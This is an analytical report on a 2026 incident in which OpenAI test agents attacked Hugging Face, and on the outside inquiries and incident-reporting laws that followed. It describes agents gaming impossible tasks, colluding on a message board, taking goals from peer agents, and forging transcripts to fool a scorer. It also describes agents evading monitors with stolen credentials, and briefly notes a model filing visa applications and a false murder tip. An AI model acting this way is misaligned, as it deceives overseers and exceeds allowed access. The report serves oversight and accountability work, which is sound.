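- They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.
- They communicated through channels that OpenAI had not given them.
- They took on goals from other agents that had no authority to set them.

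The search also showed that training had encouraged some of this behaviour. When an agent could not finish a task with its own tools, it would sometimes tamper with its surroundings, succeed and receive a reward, which made such tampering more likely. This is a deeper cause than a software vulnerability, because patching the software does not remove the tendency.

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. Its own evidence makes that hard to accept, because most of the conditions behind it were common, although their combination may have been unusual. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, tampering had increased during training, and more than a fifth of the tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

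OpenAI was much less thorough about its staff. In the companion post, it admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (the technical report says only "could") and that weaknesses in escalation had contributed to the incident. But neither document explains why on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue, or what they knew at the time. OpenAI is reviewing its response separately, but did not promise in the report to publish the results. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report for including no reasoning by employees and almost none of the models' own words. The complaint about employees is more serious, because the companion post does quote the models. HSE would expect to find root causes in the management decisions that OpenAI left out.

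OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate "key findings", but did not say which ones CrowdStrike had checked. It described CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Capital One had used the same kind of arrangement to try to keep its forensic report secret. OpenAI may have had other reasons for working through its lawyers, and it did publish a long technical account, but outsiders cannot compare that account with whatever CrowdStrike wrote.

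The action plan covers security, monitoring, model training, and incident response. Under the plan, responders must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required them to stop the test on 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is still working out which behaviour belongs in which class. The plan sets few deadlines and does not provide for an outsider to check that OpenAI has carried it out.

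OpenAI also reported that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the monitors may do less well on a different incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

### What OpenAI allowed the outsiders to do

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,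 2026) sets out the questions in full.

The answer to the seventh question was yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This does not clear OpenAI, which chose to run the test with tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them able to work for days. A company might still welcome the answer, since it moves attention from the model to the test.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last seven days. This limits the findings more than the number of questions does. The outside investigators could describe how agents behaved during the attack, but not whether the same behaviour was common elsewhere, how it had developed, or how far agents went when they attacked OpenAI itself. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, so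 the inquiry provides no evidence for OpenAI's claim that it has fixed the problem. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI first offered the team two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten at night, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. Cotra told the Times that their view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, which means a report written after two days would have missed this.

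OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. Because METR and Redwood received none of this as money, the arrangement gave them little reason to favour OpenAI. But few non-profits could afford that much analysis, and an inquiry that relies on the company's computing resources is limited by how much the company is willing to provide.

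OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. In return, the researchers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In one marked redaction, OpenAI withheld information about how it had trained and used the main model, on the grounds that this was intellectual property.

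This arrangement is much better than silent redaction because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it is. But the declaration covers only information that mattered to answering the agreed questions, so OpenAI could have removed other information without making the declaration false. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. Parties to an NTSB investigation cannot privately influence the tone of its conclusions in this way.

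About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the outside investigators could not use. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to the model after the attack was sensible, but it prevented the experiments that could best have tested the causes. Investigators could have given the same model the same task with one condition changed, such as removing the message board or making the task possible, to see whether it still attacked. Without such experiments, Wijk and colleagues had to infer the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so someone could still run the experiments.

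### Records chosen by the company and altered by the agents

The researchers' main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent had reasoned and done. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI to choose it.

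At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection will make participation look more common than it was, because agents that kept out of the attack are less likely to be included. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

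The team then tested whether large parts of the record were missing. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of a large group of agents, the team could not have matched many of the messages to an agent. The test would not reveal agents that never wrote to the board. The researchers did find some communication elsewhere, though they believe it was a small share.

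Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, partly because the agents' software had been reset. More unusually, agents had altered some of the records. Their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with the record. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

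The false entries that the team found were all small tests and easy to spot. This is weak evidence that there were no others, since a successful forgery would be hard to spot. Large-scale forgery is less likely because an agent had to set up the deception with steps that still appeared in its transcript, and agents wrote openly about what they were trying to do. The researchers could also compare transcripts with the message board, so an agent would have had to falsify both consistently. The general account of the attack is therefore more reliable than the details of what a particular agent did at a particular moment.

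Aircraft investigators seldom face this problem. A damaged flight recorder may lose data, but the aircraft has not tried to change the recording.

### When one model reads the transcripts of another

The three researchers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation".

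GPT-5.6 Sol was also the other model in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. In a June evaluation before the model's release, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The researchers were therefore relying on a model with a known tendency to cheat to determine how it and a similar model had cheated.

This could mislead them in several ways, the simplest being error. The analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and the team expects that others remain.

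Bias is harder to correct, because the mistakes are all in the same direction. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, reviewing the case, suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk told The New York Times that the analysis had been "very credulous".

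The third risk is deliberate deception by the analysis agents. The team saw no case of it but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Random checks give limited protection. If investigators check 100 randomly chosen summaries and find none false, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the summaries are false. Out of 10,000 summaries, almost 300 could still be false, and a model trying to hide something would need to falsify only the few that mattered. The calculation also assumes that the checker can recognise a false summary, which was difficult when the agents wrote in code words such as "poisoned".

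These risks affect some findings more than others. Ordinary software can check the number of messages on the board, but judgements about intentions depend much more on the model's interpretation, and a charitable interpretation will tend to make them reassuring. One of the report's most reassuring findings is that agents tampered with transcripts to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) gave the malicious code with the misleading description as typical of the worst cases they had found. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents were trying to thwart human reviewers, but it had used automated monitors for its own search, so the two findings are less independent than they look.

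Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would sabotage this inquiry, but he expects that future investigators will have more reason to worry. A model from another developer might be less likely to share the suspect model's habits, but it could still be credulous or make mistakes. Investigators will need to read more of the raw evidence themselves when a conclusion depends on what a model intended, and this will take more than six days.

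### What the outsiders added

The narrative in OpenAI's report describes what individual agents did but does not give the number that took part. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and estimated that about 700 joined the attack. By this estimate, the attack involved a large group of agents rather than a few that went wrong, and the group recruited newcomers. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others pressured agents with little time left to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

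OpenAI's companion post quoted agents that had refused to take part because the attack was unethical, but it did not say how many had refused. Wijk and colleagues found that refusals were the exception, since more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Many of those that joined recognised that the activity was wrong or outside their task and went ahead anyway.

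The outsiders also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI's technical report described the models as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents already had a way to produce the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI's companion post gives part of this explanation and adds that the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to evade. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers away from agents would do little to stop an attack by agents that already have them.

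The two reports seem to conflict about the altered transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, while Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record. OpenAI reviewed the other report before publication but did not explain the apparent discrepancy. Its new safeguards depend on monitors that read records of agents' reasoning and actions, so it needs to show that agents cannot alter those records.

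Wijk and colleagues also described the weaknesses of their own inquiry, which was perhaps their most useful addition. They explained how they got their data, what was missing, which mistakes their analysis agents had made and which questions they could not ask. OpenAI reported the results of its automated searches but did not give a comparable account of how often the monitors had been wrong.

### How it compares with a statutory investigation

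Measured against the powers and duties of the NTSB, the inquiry met few of the conditions in full.

| Feature of a statutory investigation | METR and Redwood's inquiry | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators set the scope | They agreed on it with OpenAI, which set the dates | Partly |
| They can compel evidence and testimony | They could only ask; OpenAI supplied more data and nine researchers spoke to them | No |
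| They take custody of the evidence | They read copies in OpenAI's offices | No |
| They control the tests | They chose their own analyses but could not use the main model | Partly |
| They control what they publish | They wrote the text; OpenAI could redact it | Partly |
| The company does not pay them | No payment, but free computing | Mostly |
| Somebody follows up the repairs | Out of scope | No |

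Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside one of the two organisations. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought studying the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure would reveal more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He has a good case, because if agents can take control of the systems a developer uses to contain them, it matters less which outside company they attack next.

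Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, objected to the lack of any legal check, saying there was "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, said trade secrets don't justify such narrow access, because nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property and outsiders can still examine their systems. The nuclear industry is less open with the public than this suggests, since INPO keeps its ratings secret, but the NRC's inspectors could read them.

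The researchers also needed OpenAI's goodwill for their next inquiry, and they acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on strong working relationships with companies. Nothing in their report suggests that they softened a finding for this reason, and much of it embarrassed OpenAI. But investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to accept a narrow scope, and readers cannot tell what they chose not to request.

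OpenAI was not obliged to give outside researchers access. It twice gave them more time when the first data proved inadequate, provided more than 1,000 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and let them publish details it had left out of its own report. The team finished within a month of the agreement, whereas the NTSB usually takes at least a year. Speed is valuable because developers are already training the next models. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and OpenAI told The New York Times that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

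The public learned much more about the agents than OpenAI would have disclosed, but almost nothing new about the people who were supposed to stop them. The investigation sets a better precedent than relying on a company's report alone, but it would be a bad precedent if developers came to treat a six-day inquiry into seven agreed questions as a full investigation.

### Root causes and a second review

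In late July, METR had already proposed that AI companies routinely log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, so investigating only the most famous case would leave most of them unexplained.

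The agreement with OpenAI covered only part of this proposal. Wijk and colleagues could ask how the agents had reasoned, but three questions that would have led them to the root causes were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

METR also uses "root cause" more narrowly than HSE does. METR looks for the reason a model misbehaved, while HSE would go on to ask why managers trained it that way, tested it with safeguards turned off and missed the warnings. A developer could answer all of METR's questions about a model without examining what its managers did.

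A second outside review at OpenAI examined the company's systems in more depth but disclosed less to the public. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. The two could see internal code, documentation and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI escorted them and lent them devices that stayed in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that AI companies fear embedded reviewers could carry secrets to rivals.

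The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. The researchers described the exercise as a trial of deep access and said they expected more transparency in future.

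| Work at OpenAI in 2026 | What the outsiders could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its reasoning | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve |
| The incident inquiry, July and August | Transcripts and the message board | A full report, with a statement about redactions |
| The monitoring review, July and August | Internal code, documentation and staff | A broad summary, with no independent statement about redactions |

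The monitoring review covered a subject that the incident inquiry had to leave out, and it shows why OpenAI's claims about its monitors need outside checking. The researchers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings do not disprove the claim that the later version would have caught the attack. But the public learned of the flaws eight weeks after hearing how well the monitors performed. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

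## What frontier AI developers must report by law

American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defined events within hours and file a public report within 60 days, even if no one was harmed. An airline must tell the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if one of its airliners lands on a taxiway. In both cases, the duty begins once the operator recognises that the event happened, whether or not it knows the cause or can show that the event was dangerous.

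Frontier AI developers have far fewer duties of this kind. OpenAI chose to let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face intrusion, and the American laws written for such incidents may not even have required it to report the intrusion.

### The rules in November 2026

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Developers do have duties under state AI laws, the European Union's AI Act, and older laws about listed companies and personal data.

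| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
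| SEC rule for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and in some cases regulators |

The last two rules apply to companies of every kind and fit AI incidents badly. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system has to tell investors only if it is a listed company and the intrusion matters to its investors. If the agent takes personal data from another organisation, that organisation may be the one that has to notify people, and it cannot do so until someone tells it about the intrusion.

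The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the most detailed of the AI rules. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a "large" one, with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for failing to do so. The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

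A $1 million fine does little to discourage concealment. In the disclosure model's starting case, a company does better by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above 25%, and the fine lowers that threshold only to 24.4%. The true effect may be larger, because customers could react more strongly to a company that had broken the law. SB 53 allows a separate fine for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

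California already accepts incident reports from developers and members of the public, who can submit them confidentially through a portal linked from the Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

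Article 55 of the EU AI Act already imposes a reporting duty, and a Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins only once a company places a model on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never released. If OpenAI had already placed the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the European market, the duty might apply through that model. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, a category that depends on how a system is used.

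### Testing the Hugging Face intrusion against SB 53

An incident is reportable in California if it fits any of four categories. Two of them depend on the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

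Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face intrusion with these categories within days of OpenAI's first announcement.

| Category in SB 53 | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Nobody suffered physical injury | No |
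| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but the damage was far below the threshold | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody suffered physical injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Disputed | Unclear |

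The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had tried to pass its test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena could also see the agents as simply using every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

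Wijk and colleagues published evidence in August that agents had falsified transcripts to fool an automated scorer, which makes deception much more likely. The scorer may not count as "monitoring" under SB 53, because its purpose is to mark the test. But according to The Next Web, the agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies and obtained credentials for the tool that had alerted OpenAI's staff. Using stolen credentials to get past a monitor could be deception, although stealing them is not deception in itself.

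The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. Its staff designed the test to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks in a controlled environment, and nothing suggests that they wanted to see whether the models would deceive them or attack a real company. The exception is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report the tests that found it.

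Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. The ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own could let a model do more damage, but so could most other improvements in its abilities, and this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. Someone arguing for disclosure could reply that the law's list of dangerous conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and that these agents did both. The August evidence therefore makes the case for reporting stronger than it was in July, but OpenAI's lawyers could still reasonably argue that the law did not apply.

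Most of the other incidents of 2026 fit the definition even less. Claude's false murder tip could have misled the police, but SB 53 covers only deception against the developer. The visa applications hurt nobody. Even a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable under the first category unless it caused death or bodily injury.

### Conclusions the developer has to reach first

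A reporting law is supposed to give officials information they don't have. The three categories that require harm do this badly, because officials would probably hear about an AI system that had killed 50 people even if its developer didn't report it. An earlier report of a failure that hurt nobody would be more useful. Such reports are already useful in other industries, where nuclear plants warn each other about problems with relief valves and airlines warn each other about misread approach charts.

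The deception category covers some failures of that kind, but the developer has to investigate before it can tell whether the category applies. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. If the 15 days began then, a report was due by 4 August. The outside researchers did not publish their evidence of falsified transcripts until 26 August, though OpenAI may have known part of this sooner. A developer can easily miss a 15-day deadline for reporting deception if it needs longer than that to establish that deception occurred.

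SB 53 could also mean that the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers that an incident qualifies. That would be fairer to a developer that honestly doesn't know whether an incident qualifies, but it would also give developers a reason to investigate slowly. A developer might never have to report an incident if it doesn't decide whether its model was deceptive.

The developer also decides alone whether an incident is reportable. The Office of Emergency Services sees the incidents that a company reports, but not those it has considered and ruled out. As in hospitals, incidents can go unreported even when nobody intends to hide them, because staff may not think of them as reportable. "Deceptive" is much harder to apply than "harm", because it depends partly on what a model intended, and researchers disagree about how to establish that.

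Even a qualifying incident requires only a very short report:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with the developer's own internal use of the model.

A report on the Hugging Face intrusion could have met these requirements without mentioning the warnings that OpenAI staff saw in May and June. It could also have left out how secure the test environment was, how long the intrusion went undetected and when OpenAI planned to resume testing. Arnold and Llerena list all of these among the questions that matter for judging the incident. SB 53 allows a developer to send California an amended report if it learns more, but does not require it. By contrast, European aviation law requires an airline that finds a safety risk to report follow-up results.

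SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the victim. The developer must report urgent cases to a suitable authority and other cases to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not require either body to warn an organisation attacked by a model. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so a 15-day deadline would not have made it act sooner even if the incident had qualified.

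SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous research model before any incident. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip or weaken an assessment if the law requires summaries without setting minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. SB 53 reduces this incentive somewhat, because a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses such risks and can be fined for not following it.

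### Reasons for a high threshold

The first practical problem with a lower threshold is the number of reports. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every case of cheating, officials could spend most of their time reading about failed software exercises. Developers might also send vague reports about everything, to be safe.

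How much the number of reports matters depends on which events the law requires developers to report. At the rate of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its first search, a million test runs would produce about 43 reports, which a small office could read. Other developers' rates may differ, but the example shows that a law can set a low threshold for reporting without covering every cheating attempt. The large number of possible reports is a good argument against requiring developers to report any "unexpected behaviour", but a weaker one against requiring them to report unauthorised access.

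Reporting also takes time from the people trying to stop an incident. An engineer revoking stolen credentials should not have to spend the afternoon writing to several governments. This justifies a high threshold for detailed reports, as Arnold and Llerena accept, but not for the four items SB 53 requires, which a company lawyer could write up in an hour.

A broad duty may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found the false murder tip because it widened its search to less serious behaviour. If every discovery brought a compulsory report and perhaps an investigation, managers at another company might decide not to search further. SB 53 adds to this temptation because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't found. A narrow duty leaves companies freer to search, but the public may never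 hear what they find.

Finally, reports can leak. A report written soon after an intrusion may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and an office that collected such reports from every frontier developer would attract hackers. Reports may also reveal how a company trains or tests its models. But most of this danger comes from technical details, and developers could notify officials of an incident without them. California asks for few details and keeps the reports secret, so the risk of leaks does not explain why its threshold is so high.

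Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, and calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A high reporting threshold is much harder to defend for this purpose than it would be if the law were mainly meant to punish developers, because a company should not be punished for every odd thing its model does.

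### Who may read the reports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes nuclear plants' event reports, but California exempts AI developers' incident reports from its public-records law. The exemption covers the whole report, including the date. Officials can withhold a report without showing that its release would cause harm, which federal agencies generally must show under the Freedom of Information Act. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but a poor reason to withhold a two-year-old report of a problem the developer has since fixed.

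The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The permitted recipients don't include other developers, other states or foreign governments. No one in the system has INPO's job of identifying events that could happen at other companies and warning those companies.

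The rules are stricter for summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision for passing on incident reports does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena consider such limits a mistake because the summaries are among the documents most likely to contain information that matters to national security. A state agency may lack both the expertise to understand a warning about an unreleased model and the authority to act on it. They also note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials could conceivably learn about an incident at an American company from the EU.

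From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity is difficult with so few developers. "One developer's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models" would identify OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news, but a description as vague as "one incident involving deception" would tell readers almost nothing. If companies conclude that none of their incidents qualified, the report will list no incidents, and readers could mistake that for evidence that nothing went wrong.

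California's Department of Technology must also review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by the same date. It has to advise on who counts as a frontier developer and which models the law covers, but not on what counts as a critical safety incident. Its advice could therefore keep the law up to date with the size of models while the reporting threshold stayed the same.

SB 53 gives employees a way to report what their company does not. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This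 part of the law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

An employee who claims retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

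These protections are strong for the people they cover. An engineer who responds to security alerts would probably qualify, but one who trains models might not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. If the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the narrow definition of a reportable incident, keeping quiet about it would not have violated the reporting duty. An employee who wanted to tell the attorney general might then have had to rely on the danger to the public, rather than a breach of that duty, to be protected.

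### Federal demands without a federal law

In October 2026 the federal government began demanding incident reports, although it had passed no law requiring them. President Trump had set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The administration officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than people.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip, the task force said that companies must disclose incidents involving their models without delay and repair the harm. It called this a critical national-security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish news report that draws on Axios, notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

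Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the US AI task force. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that he expects the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department to enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety, for instance by concealing a known weakness, and prosecutors can use existing laws on fraud and cybercrime. They could use these powers to punish a developer for some kinds of concealment, but the powers don't create a general duty to report.

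The task force's demand may still have some effect. Microsoft cooperated with a review board that had no power to compel evidence, and a frontier developer has many reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. But a demand that depends on goodwill is least likely to work when a company most wants to keep an incident quiet, and this one left developers unsure which events it covered. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, is now working on a process for labs to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

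Clayton's task force is considering whether to recommend mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to advise the president, so its recommendations are due in February 2027.

Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, have defined the events they would like to be told about. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST develops technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity, and CISA defends civilian networks.

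The guidance defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

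This definition does not require injury or deception, so it is easier to apply than SB 53 to several of the events of 2026. The last two rows below are hypothetical.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission in May | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes |
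| Claude submits real visa applications | No | Probably, as Hoefer argues |
| A human hacker steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, because no agent acted on its own |
| An attacker hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them, exposing private data | Not unless there is serious harm | No, because an attacker gave the instructions |

The first row matters most because if OpenAI had treated the forbidden internet access in May as a control incident and told the government, officials would have had a warning more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition is vague in places. It covers implicit limits as well as written ones, and companies will have to decide which actions are "significant", so two developers could classify the same behaviour differently. A developer may also need to investigate whether an attacker had instructed the agent,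 though it could report the event before it knew.

The reporting practices go much further than SB 53. Developers should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through to reach its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those who must respond. After meeting any legal duties, they should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explain why the agent acted as it did. They should also preserve model weights, logs and reasoning so that somebody can reconstruct the events. Investigators should check key facts themselves and cross-check with models from a different family. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully meet that standard.

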